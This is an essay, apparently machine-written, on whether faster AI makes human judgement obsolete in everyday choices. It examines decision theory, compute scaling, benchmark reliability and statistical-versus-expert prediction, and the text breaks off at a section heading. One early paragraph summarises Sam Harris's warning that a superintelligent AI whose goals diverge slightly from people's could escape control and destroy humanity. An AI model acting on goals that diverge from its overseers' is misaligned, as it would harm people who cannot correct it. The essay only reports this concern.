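# Would faster AI make human judgement obsolete in everyday decisions?

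## The argument that faster machines should decide

Everyday decisions are the choices people make about their own lives, from a route home to a job or a marriage. Software has helped with the small ones for years by suggesting roads, films and songs. People now bring the big ones to large language models (LLMs). These are artificial intelligence (AI) systems, trained on text, that answer in ordinary language, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In May 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said that young users "don't really make life decisions without asking ChatGPT what they should do" (Fortune, 2025). By July he was calling that kind of reliance "bad and dangerous", according to Storyboard18's *Sam Altman sounds alarm over AI dependence among teens* (2025).

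Asking a machine for its opinion still leaves the decision with the person who asked. Delegation goes further: it means letting another person or a system make the decision, or following its advice without weighing it. A popular line of thought says that people should delegate, and that before long they will have no good reason to do anything else. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. Intelligence is information processing in physical systems.
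2. Machines process information faster and more reliably than people do.
3. So machines are more intelligent than people, or will be.
4. More intelligence gives better decisions.
5. So machines decide better than people, in private life as elsewhere.
6. So human judgement is obsolete in private life.

This argument is a reconstruction. Several well-known people hold parts of it, but none of those quoted below defends all of it, and one thinks its conclusion would be a disaster.

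The argument depends largely on what its terms mean. Information processing means turning inputs into outputs through physical steps, in a brain or a machine, that can be described as computation. Intelligence is the ability to reach goals across many kinds of task, whether or not those goals are worth reaching, so an intelligent person can still want something foolish. Judgement means deciding what to do in a particular case, which includes deciding what matters in it. Calling judgement obsolete therefore means that a person's own weighing of the matter no longer adds anything, or makes things worse. This is a stronger claim than saying that machines give useful help.

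### Who holds which step

The first step comes almost word for word from *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, a 2016 TED talk by the neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris. He lists three assumptions that anyone who doubts that superintelligent machines are coming would have to challenge: that "intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems", that people will keep improving their machines, and that humans are nowhere near the peak of intelligence. He supports the first by pointing to the brain. Brains are made of atoms and think flexibly across many domains, so some arrangement of atoms can do it. He expects engineers to find another arrangement that can, if nothing stops them.

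Harris also supplies the most quoted figure about speed, that electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones. A machine no cleverer than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT would then do some 20,000 years of human-level intellectual work in a week. A million weeks is a little over 19,000 years, so the arithmetic is right if the premise is correct. He concludes that machines could leave people behind "by virtue of speed alone".

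None of this is about whether to take a job or whom to marry. Harris is arguing that people may lose control of what they build, because "the slightest divergence between their goals and our own could destroy us". He compares it to the way builders treat ants: nobody hates them, and the building goes up anyway. Even his best case, a machine that behaves exactly as its makers intended, concerns the end of drudgery and of most intellectual work, after which people would be free to play Frisbee. His warning also relies on a distinction that the six steps blur. A machine can be far more competent than people and still have goals at odds with theirs, and if competence always brought the right goals along with it there would be much less to be afraid of. (Harris has argued elsewhere that science can settle questions of value, but the talk makes no use of that view.)

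Some critics reject the assumption that faster computers are more intelligent. One of them reviewed *Homo Deus*, by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, in the journal Inference (2018). The hostile review denies that anyone knows the brain to be a computer, except in the loose sense in which a weather system is one. As for computers getting faster, the reviewer writes that "an argument is required to show that by going faster, they are getting smarter". The reviewer's reason is that, according to the theory of computation, a much simpler machine could work out anything a supercomputer can, given enough time. The reviewer also doubts that the computers of 2017 were any more intelligent than those of 1950. That is hard to maintain if intelligence means the ability to reach goals across many kinds of task, since the later machines plainly reached more of them. But the request for an argument is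 fair, because speed and intelligence are different properties. Anyone who infers greater intelligence from greater speed needs to explain what the extra speed makes possible.

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who spent much of his career studying errors in judgement and choice, comes closest to defending the whole argument. *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"* (Kahneman, 2019) contains remarks he made at a conference of economists in 2017. He said that the brain is a wonderful computer that happens to be made of meat, and that he saw no reason to set limits on what AI could eventually do.

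Kahneman's case rests more on reliability than on speed. He says people are noisy, meaning that they give different answers to the same question on different occasions. He cites a finding about clinicians who predict an outcome for a large number of cases. A simple equation fitted to a clinician's predictions, and never to the outcomes themselves, predicts the outcomes better than the clinician does, because it applies the clinician's own habits of judgement consistently. Kahneman thinks the same holds for private choices, where a program that observes what a person chooses "will make better choices for the individual" because it will be free of noise. His general advice was to "replace humans by algorithms whenever possible". Other speakers had suggested that evaluation, or judging how good or bad an outcome is, might remain a human speciality, but Kahneman did not see why it should.

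That is close to the full argument, though it leaves out the million-fold speed advantage. It also applies a finding about predictions to choices about how to live. Somebody could check each of the clinicians' predictions against what happened, but a person choosing how to live has no correct answer to check against, so the finding cannot by itself establish the claim about choices.

Harari agrees with much of this argument and dreads it. In the Nautilus interview *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, given around the publication of his 2018 book *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, he says that algorithms don't have to be perfect to win people's trust, only "better, on average, than human beings". He thinks they can meet that standard because people often make terrible mistakes, even in the most important decisions of their lives. He is happy to let computers drive. Traffic accidents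 kill more than a million people a year, nearly all of them because of bad human decisions, and he guesses that computer drivers might prevent 90 percent of the accidents. Asked when it would be a bad idea to give algorithms authority, he names decisions about what to study, where to live, whom to marry and whom to vote for.

Harari (2018), in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, describes a student choosing a degree under pressure from parents and friends, influenced by films and advertisements, and with only a vague idea of what a given profession demands. He finds it easy to imagine that AI could one day make better decisions about careers, "and perhaps even about relationships". But he worries that if AI made those decisions, life would stop being "a drama of decision making". He imagines Anna Karenina asking her phone whether to stay with her husband or run off with Vronsky, and wonders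 what sort of life that would be.

He expects the change to come anyway, and gradually. People follow a recommendation, it works out, and they follow the next one. After a couple of years with Google Maps, he says, they no longer have a feel for their own city, and authority has in practice shifted to the algorithm, though it is still theirs in theory. In another essay, Luckbox's *A Future Without Free Will*, he writes that once algorithms understand a person's feelings better than the person does, "authority will probably shift from humans to computers". An earlier essay of his, excerpted in Seenthis' *#Dataism*, attributes the enthusiasm for this shift to others, the "high-tech gurus and Silicon Valley prophets" who are creating a story that makes the authority of algorithms legitimate.

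"Obsolete" can mean two things. Harari forecasts that people will stop using their judgement, while the conclusion of the six-step argument is that they have no reason to go on using it. Either could be true without the other. People might, for bad reasons, gradually leave decisions to machines, or they might stubbornly go on choosing for themselves after they no longer had good reason to.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the idea furthest, in a thought experiment. His 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, as The Independent describes it, imagines a civilisation, years or millennia away, in which AI can do virtually everything better than people can. Bostrom finds it conceivable that parents there would slightly harm their children whenever they did some of the parenting themselves. He uses the scenario to ask what would give a life purpose under such conditions, and it is not evidence about what people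 should delegate today.

### What goes into a decision

To see where speed and accuracy could help, it is useful to take a decision apart. Decision theory, the study of how beliefs and desires should fit together in a choice, has a standard way of doing this, and it covers everything from taking a bus or a taxi to choices that change a society. Suppose a person has several options. For each option, she lists the ways things could turn out. She estimates how likely each of those outcomes is if she takes the option, and she scores each outcome by how much she values it. She multiplies every score by its probability and adds up the results. The total is the option's expected utility, and the theory tells her to take the option with the highest total. In symbols:

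EU(a) = Σₛ P(s|a) × U(s)

Here a is an option, s is a possible outcome, P(s|a) is the probability of s if she does a, and U(s) is the value she puts on s. The sum runs over every s. U is her utility function, and the probabilities P(s|a) are a prediction of what would happen under each option.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the formula with an umbrella. The chance of rain is 60 percent. Carrying the umbrella scores 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home scores 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry, which averages 4, so the walker should take it. If the scores are instead 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking dry with free hands, leaving it at home averages 4.4 and is the better choice. The advice reverses because the walker's strength of feeling about each outcome has changed, even though the forecast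 and his ranking of the outcomes are the same.

The scores reflect what the person choosing cares about, which need not be money or even her own comfort. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the standard theory sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate. It deals with the means to people's ends, the things they want for their own sake, and takes those ends as given. The theory also has rivals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing account of how to choose means to ends, but discusses four major challenges to it, including one from goods that are hard to measure on a common scale.

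Moving for a job is a harder case than the umbrella. Suppose a woman has a decent job in the city where her friends live, and a firm in a city far away offers her a better-paid one. If she goes, there are three possible outcomes, with probabilities invented for this example: she does well at work and makes new friends (50 percent), she does well at work but is lonely (30 percent), or the job goes badly and she is lonely too (20 percent). If she stays, her life carries on much as it is. On a scale where the best of these outcomes is 10 and the worst is 0, she rates her present life at 6.

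The decision then depends on how she scores the middle outcome, in which she is successful but lonely. If she scores it 7, moving comes to 7.1 and she should go. If she scores it 2, moving comes to 5.6 and she should stay. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave the theory its modern form in 1944, derived such scores from preferences between gambles. A score of 7 means she is indifferent between having the middle outcome for certain and taking a gamble with a 70 percent chance of the best outcome and a 30 percent chance of the worst. For a score of 2, the equivalent gamble has a 20 percent chance of the best outcome and an 80 percent chance of the worst.

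A machine could estimate her chances more accurately. It might have data on how often people in her line of work succeed after a move, or how long newcomers to that city take to make friends. Even if it could tell her with certainty that she would do well and be lonely, she would still have to compare that life with the one she has now, and neither the forecast nor the salary would settle the comparison. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738 that the same sum is worth different amounts to different people, so a rich man might sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 when a pauper should not. A pay rise that would free one person from debt might barely matter to another.

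Prediction, then, supplies P, and U must come from somewhere else. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) build an economic model on that division in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*. They argue that recent progress in AI is progress in prediction, which they define broadly as using known information to generate new information. They use "judgment" more narrowly than in ordinary speech, to mean working out the payoffs. Their example is a bank looking at a credit-card transaction. The decision would be easy if the bank knew whether the transaction was fraudulent. Because it has only a probability, it also has to know how bad it would be to turn away an honest customer and how bad to let a thief through. A fraud detector does not measure either harm. Their model assumes that only humans can work out these payoffs, because there was, at the time, no way for an AI to work out a utility function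 that resides in a human being. Kahneman's program, which watches a person's choices and then chooses for her, would do what they assumed a machine could not. Working out a person's utility function from what they do or say is called preference inference.

A more modest arrangement gives people the scores and lets them choose the weights. In *A comment on "Algorithms as a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium"*, Nagaraj (2025) recalls helping his father buy a car with a tool printed in a magazine. The magazine rated each car for fuel efficiency, comfort and looks. Readers decided how much weight to give each rating, then picked the car with the highest weighted sum. He considers choosing between job offers the same kind of decision. The woman with the offer could do something similar if she knows her weights, but if she has never lived far from her friends, she may not know how much being near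 them matters to her.

Finding the fastest route home is a different kind of decision. The word "fastest" settles U, because fewer minutes are better and nothing else counts. The remaining question is about traffic, and a machine with live data from thousands of phones can answer it better than the driver can. If it is wrong, she loses ten minutes and can try the other road tomorrow. Someone who takes the job in the distant city can't make that comparison, because she never sees the life she would have had by staying. But if the driver likes the road along the river, even the drive home can become the other sort of decision, because time is no longer all that counts.

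### The steps that need testing

The argument opens with the claim that intelligence is information processing, but depends on it less than that position suggests. Someone could accept the claim completely and still ask what it implies for the woman with the job offer. The later steps need more scrutiny. Does faster and more reliable computation improve a decision, and if so, which part of it? Can machines predict the course of a particular life as well as they predict traffic? Can a machine infer U from a person's behaviour, or does greater intelligence discover by itself which ends are worth having? And does someone who has not yet decided what she cares about always have a U to infer?

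The last step of the argument, from "machines decide better" to "human judgement is obsolete", is open to question because a person might have reasons to make a decision herself even when a machine would make it better. It also matters how following machine advice affects people, and how it affects a society in which nearly everyone does so.

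## What faster computation adds to a decision

When people say that a machine processes information better than they do, they could mean that it calculates faster, uses a better method that needs fewer calculations, has information they lack, or is more reliable. A more reliable machine is right more often and gives the same answer to the same question. A phone that finds the fastest route home has all four advantages over the driver, but the live traffic data matters most. Without that data, a phone with a chip ten times as fast would choose a route a fraction of a second sooner but would still recommend the jammed road.

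Step 3 of the argument, that machines are or will be more intelligent than people, is appealing in large part because machines compute so fast.

### How much faster machines are

DeVita, in *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?*, cites a comparison of signal speeds. Human nerves carry signals at up to 120 metres a second, while electronic signals travel at close to the speed of light, about 300 million metres a second, which is roughly 2.5 million times as fast. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* compares operating rates instead. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a processor of that time ran at two billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. Both ratios are larger than Harris's figure of one million.

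These ratios compare individual components, but a brain runs many components at once. *There Are Conscious and Unconscious Agendas in the Brain* points out that an adult needs about two tenths of a second to respond to something she sees, which would be very slow for a computer, but that the brain's strength lies in many systems working simultaneously and drawing on a large store of background knowledge.

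The gap is far smaller on whole tasks. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gives software tasks to skilled professionals and to AI agents, which are models that work through a task step by step using tools. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the agents are typically "several times faster" than people on the tasks they complete. This advantage comes partly from their method rather than faster computation, because they take fewer steps and often write a program in one go where a person would revise it repeatedly.

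The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information a second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. They count only the possible actions that would have made a difference to the task. A fast typist produces two words a second, or ten characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. The force of each keystroke doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text. A champion at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded first looks at it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he takes in about 65 bits in that time, or 12 a second. The senses gather roughly a billion bits a second, and Zheng and Meister say nobody can explain why so little of it reaches behaviour.

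One objection is that the result depends on what one counts. *What Needs to be Known* (2025), a paper on comparing animal communication with speech, gives estimates of about 39 bits a second for speech measured by its sounds and about 13 measured by its words. Zheng and Meister's table runs from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to as many as 50 for recognising objects. They reply that a factor of five or ten hardly matters beside a gap of a hundred million. Another objection is that people take in much more than they are conscious of. Zheng and Meister respond with the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens' brains rewired, but the change in the range of angles they saw amounts to only about two bits of information.

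The figure measures output but not the work behind it, which is a more serious problem for anyone using it to rank minds. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains the measure as the rate at which a person can form and select distinctions and turn them into outcomes. Suppose the woman with the job offer in a distant city thinks about it for three weeks and then says no. Her answer carries at most one bit, so her throughput on the decision is about half a millionth of a bit per second. A machine that said no after one second would have nearly two million times her throughput, but its answer would be no better than hers.

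### Thinking faster and thinking better

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes speed superintelligence from quality superintelligence, and both from a third kind in which many smaller minds work together. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom's example of speed is a simulated brain running at ten thousand times the normal rate, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. He illustrates quality with the gap in intelligence between people and other animals. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had illustrated the difference between speed and quality in 1993 by asking whether a dog's mind, run very fast for the equivalent of a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight.

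Bostrom thinks speed matters, because a fast mind of human quality could use its extra time to design a better mind, so speed might eventually lead to quality. Someone who had to answer the job offer by Friday would benefit from a century of thinking time before then. She could work through every consideration she knows of and find ones she had missed. But no new facts about the distant city would reach her, because life there would still move at its normal pace.

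Planning shows how quickly a difficult problem can use up extra speed. Take a planner that has ten options at each step and checks every possible sequence. One step ahead there are 10 sequences, two steps ahead there are 100, and six steps ahead there are a million. If a machine has time to check a million sequences, it can look six steps ahead. A machine a million times faster can check a trillion, which is 10¹², so it can look twelve steps ahead. The million-fold increase has bought six more steps. In general:

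extra steps = log(speed-up) / log(options per step)

With a hundred options at each step, the same increase buys three steps, and with only two options it buys about twenty.

A better method can provide nearly all the benefit of the faster machine without new hardware. In a game where two players take turns and each has ten possible moves, a full search twelve moves deep ends in a trillion positions. Alpha–beta pruning, a standard technique, drops a line of play as soon as it finds a reply that makes the line worse than one already examined. In the best case, it examines only about two million of the trillion positions and still picks the same move.

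Route finding works in a similar way. A driver who passes 30 junctions with three ways on at each has about 200 trillion possible sequences of turns. Her phone can find the quickest route without checking them all, because many routes meet at the same junctions. Once the program has found the quickest way to a junction, it can discard every slower way there, along with all the longer routes that begin with them. Edsger Dijkstra published this method in 1959, when computers were extremely slow.

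### Asking the same source a hundred times

Speed can also buy accuracy, because a fast machine can answer the same question many times while a person answers it once. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a source picks the right one with probability p. Someone asks it 101 times and goes with the majority. If the answers are independent, so that one mistake makes another no more likely, the chance that the majority is right is:

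P(majority right) = Σₖ C(101, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 51 to 101

Here k is the number of right answers, and C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 101 answers are right. The result is about 98 percent for a source that is right 60 percent of the time, but about 2 percent for a source that is right 40 percent of the time. Under Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), a majority vote amplifies whatever tendency the source already has, so somebody who doesn't know whether the source is right more than half the time can't tell whether the vote is helping.

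The calculation also shows the limit of Kahneman's case for reliability, because noise cancels out over many answers but a consistent error does not. If an adviser always gives too much weight to salary, a hundred consultations will repeat the same bad advice and make it seem more certain.

The calculation assumes independent answers, but repeated answers from an LLM are not independent in that sense. They differ because the model picks its words partly at random, but they all come from the same trained network and respond to the same wording of the question. A fact missing from the model is missing for every answer. The model may therefore get some questions right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. If a model always gets the same 60 questions in a hundred right and the other 40 wrong, its accuracy is 60 percent, whether it answers each question once or votes 101 times.

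METR looked at how an agent running GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, did on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. Its results varied between attempts on the remaining third, and only those tasks were likely to benefit much from a few more attempts. Asking another company's model helps more if the two models make different mistakes, but companies train their models on much of the same public text, so their mistakes may overlap.

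### More computing before the answer

Recent models use extra computing more productively than by repetition. An LLM produces text in small pieces, or tokens, and does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each, so it can do little calculation if it has to answer at once. Developers now train models to write out long working first, in which they can break a problem into parts, try an approach, check it and start again. A program can also collect many attempts and select one, or let the model keep notes and run code. People in the field call all of this test-time or inference-time compute, because it happens when someone uses the model, after training.

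ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, shows that faster computation can matter a lot, but that other things do too. It consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. Humans can solve all of the games. The score depends on how many actions a player needs as well as whether the player finishes.

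ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the model that OpenAI launched in September 2026. ARC Prize ran it at six settings of reasoning effort and in two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the state of the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The Standard harness treats every company's models alike, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own model: it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses long histories. These are the scores and running costs on ARC Prize's Semi-Private games, which are separate from its public ones:

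| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| high | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

In the Standard harness, raising Astra's effort setting from low to maximum more than triples its score, although low effort does worse than none. In the Provider Adapter harness, the setting hardly matters. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness beats Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. The better scores did not take more computing. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the runs that preserved its reasoning used 49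 percent fewer tokens and finished about 3.66 times faster.

OpenAI had noticed the same effect with its previous model. The two settings in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) retain GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condense long histories. The gain came from the information available to the model. A model without its earlier reasoning has to work out again why it made its last move, or guess.

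The harness also matters for measuring progress. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, but TNW, which had made that comparison itself, notes that the lower figure came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the improvement is from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still very large.

Extra computing helps most clearly when a person or program can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in one attempt out of ten, and its attempts are independent. Fifty attempts will include at least one success 99.5 percent of the time. If each attempt is a program, a programmer with a good automatic test can run it on all fifty and keep one that passes. Without a test, she has no way to pick a working program from the fifty, about 45 of which won't work.

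Checking also matters in training. In reinforcement learning, the developer's software rewards attempts that end in the right answer, which makes the model more likely to work that way again. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, says this method has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the results. The method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction.

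METR's latest tests were partly about that difference. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers tasks that are much longer than before and more open-ended. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, and Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The results fit the explanation that progress is slower where answers can't be marked automatically. But two tasks at one organisation don't establish a permanent limit, and developers may find ways to train models for such work.

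A woman with a job offer can check the take-home pay, the rent and the length of the commute, so she would soon notice if a model got them wrong. She has no similar way to check whether she should accept. A model could write fifty careful analyses in a few minutes, some for and some against, but she would have no test for picking the right one and might well choose the one that reads best.

### How reliable the machines are

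Another claim in step 2 is that machines are more reliable than people. This is undisputed for arithmetic, but not for LLMs and the agents built on them. METR's time horizons give some idea of how their reliability changes as tasks get longer. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert and, for each model, fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from that time. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 percent chance of success, and the 80 percent horizon is the length at which it predicts an 80 percent chance. Neither measures how long a model can work on its own.

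A model's time horizons at 50 percent and 80 percent reliability can be far apart. tdo (2025), in the forum post *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. Requiring the higher success rate cut the task length by more than 80 percent. The technology writer Ramez Naam gives the 80 percent horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, as 4 hours on METR's chart (Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*). METR put the model's 50 percent horizon at 16 hours or more, but warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. The newer model could therefore complete longer tasks at 80 percent reliability than GPT-5 could at 50 percent, but its own two figures were still far apart.

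These numbers are rough. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, discusses the estimate of about 12 hours for another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long people would need for them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

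The horizons also don't show that people are more reliable. METR generally estimates a task's length from the people who finished it, so there is no human success rate to compare with a model's 80 percent. The horizons do show that a model's reliability depends heavily on the task, so "machines are more reliable" is too general a claim to support an argument. An 80 percent success rate means failure one time in five. That may be fine for a film recommendation, but few people would accept it from someone handling their mortgage. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

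Everyday work is messier than METR's tasks, which come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Naam compares the 4 hours on METR's chart with figures that AI companies have published about their own staff's work. On his reading, the 80 percent horizon for this work is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and the comparison mixes different models and ways of timing people. Even so, those differences don't easily explain such a large gap.

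OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 its agents independently completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 23 and 13 percent in March. Success varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 percent at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real work tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard the institute expects of an employee. AI is becoming more reliable at this sort of work very quickly, but it started from a low level.

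### Whether this makes machines more intelligent

Whether step 3 follows from any of this depends on what intelligence is. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter surveyed dozens of definitions and in 2007 proposed one that captured what they had in common: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It is close to the definition in use here. They also gave it a mathematical form:

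Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment that responds to the agent's actions and gives rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate and gives more weight to simpler ones, which have a smaller K(μ). Nobody can calculate the sum exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program.

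This formula does not include speed. The agent and the environment take turns, and the environment waits for each move. Two agents that always make the same moves get the same score, even if one takes a second per move and the other takes a year. Speed helps only where the environment has a deadline, as most real ones do, or where the extra time lets the agent find better moves. Under this definition, step 3 needs evidence that machines achieve more in total across the whole range of environments, though they could do worse than people in some of them.

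François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the first ARC benchmark, objected in 2019 that this kind of measure rewards skill regardless of how the agent acquired it. With enough practice or built-in knowledge, a system can excel at one task and still be unable to do the next. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it has had and how unfamiliar the tasks are. An LLM has learned from more text than a person could read in many lifetimes. If it drafts a good contract, a follower of Legg and Hutter can count that in its favour, but Chollet would first ask how many contracts it had learned from. His version of step 3 is therefore harder to establish, because machines would have to pick up unfamiliar skills from as little experience as people need.

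Until recently that would have been a good reason to reject step 3, and ARC Prize itself expected machines to keep needing more actions than people to learn its games. It tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. In the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96 percent of levels, and on average about half as many. The people had no notepad, and the comparison leaves out everything Astra learned in training. But the games are new and need only very basic knowledge, so training can't have supplied the solutions directly.

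OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people might look back on Astra as the arrival of artificial general intelligence, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize doesn't make that claim. It defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

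Astra's result is still much better evidence for step 3 than any figure about nerves and circuits. ARC Prize counts actions, so running an older model a million times faster, with the same moves, would not have raised its score. Current systems have better methods, make better use of what they have already seen, and can learn some new tasks from less experience than most people need. All of that is information processing, as step 1 says, so it shouldn't surprise anyone who accepts step 1. But step 1 is also true of a fast machine that plays badly, so speed alone can't establish step 3.

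## Where machines predict better than people and where outcomes resist prediction

The best evidence for letting machines take over part of a decision concerns prediction, the P in the expected utility formula. Much of this evidence has nothing to do with speed. Psychologists were collecting it by the mid-twentieth century, using equations simple enough to work out by hand.

### Simple rules against experts

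A statistical rule takes a few facts about a case, called cues, and turns each into a number. It multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A university might use a rule like this to predict how well applicants will do, with test results and school grades as the cues. The weights usually come from data on how past students did. An expert looks at the same cues, and often others, and combines them in her head.

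In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared statistical predictions with those of experts, on subjects such as parole violations, success in training and recovery from mental illness. The statistical method did at least as well as the experts in every study, even though many of the equations could have been much better. In a study of patients having electroshock therapy, an equation clearly beat the psychiatric staff at predicting who would improve. Some of the equation's inputs were vague impressions of the kind that psychiatrists routinely form. The experts were weak at combining the information, though they may have been perfectly good at gathering it.

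In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that statistical methods were about 10 percent more accurate than experts on average. The methods did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts did substantially better in 6 to 16 percent. Most of the rest were close to ties. By one count, the experts did substantially better in only eight studies, and in seven of those they had information that the statistical method lacked. The experts' experience made little difference, and they did relatively worse when the information included an interview.

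One reason is the noise that Kahneman described. Suppose an expert uses a sensible rule in her head but applies it unevenly, so that her mood or the previous case pushes each prediction up or down at random. If n is the share of the variation in her predictions that comes from this noise, then:

r(expert) = r(rule) × √(1 − n)

Here r is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. If the rule alone would reach an r of 0.50 and a third of the variation in her predictions is noise, she reaches about 0.41. The equation gives the same case the same score every time, so it loses no accuracy to noise.

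Experts also give cues the wrong weights, but a rule can predict better than they do without having exactly the right ones. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes examined rules whose weights had not been fitted to outcomes. One of his examples was graduate admissions at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings of applicants correlated only 0.19 with the ratings that faculty gave the same students years later. The correlation was 0.48 for a sum of test scores, undergraduate grades and the quality of the undergraduate college, with equal weight on each. Weights fitted to some of the students gave only 0.38 when Dawes applied them to others, because weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect its coincidences. With data on several hundred psychiatric patients, fitted weights did better than equal ones. Whoever designs a rule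 still has to choose relevant cues and know whether each should raise or lower the score.

*The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) describes Dawes's even simpler rule for marriages, which subtracts the number of times a couple argues from the number of times they have sex. In one set of data, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, while 28 of 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued. The samples were tiny, though later small studies had similar results. The rule also measures only how a couple is doing now, so it could not have predicted on their wedding day how the marriage would go.

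The philosophers Bishop and Trout argue from this research that experts making high-stakes judgements would often do better to ignore most of the evidence, and sometimes to defer to a formula simple enough for a clever eight-year-old. This is reasonable advice for a parole board predicting who will reoffend, but like Kahneman's finding about clinicians, it applies only to questions whose answers someone can check.

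Dawes gives an example of a public decision that separated the two kinds of question. The Denver police wanted a new bullet, and the city was divided over it. Ballistics experts rated the available bullets on how well they stopped a suspect, how badly they injured him and how much they endangered bystanders. Deciding how much each of these mattered was up to the city's representatives, and the final choice gave them equal weight.

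### Broken legs and bail

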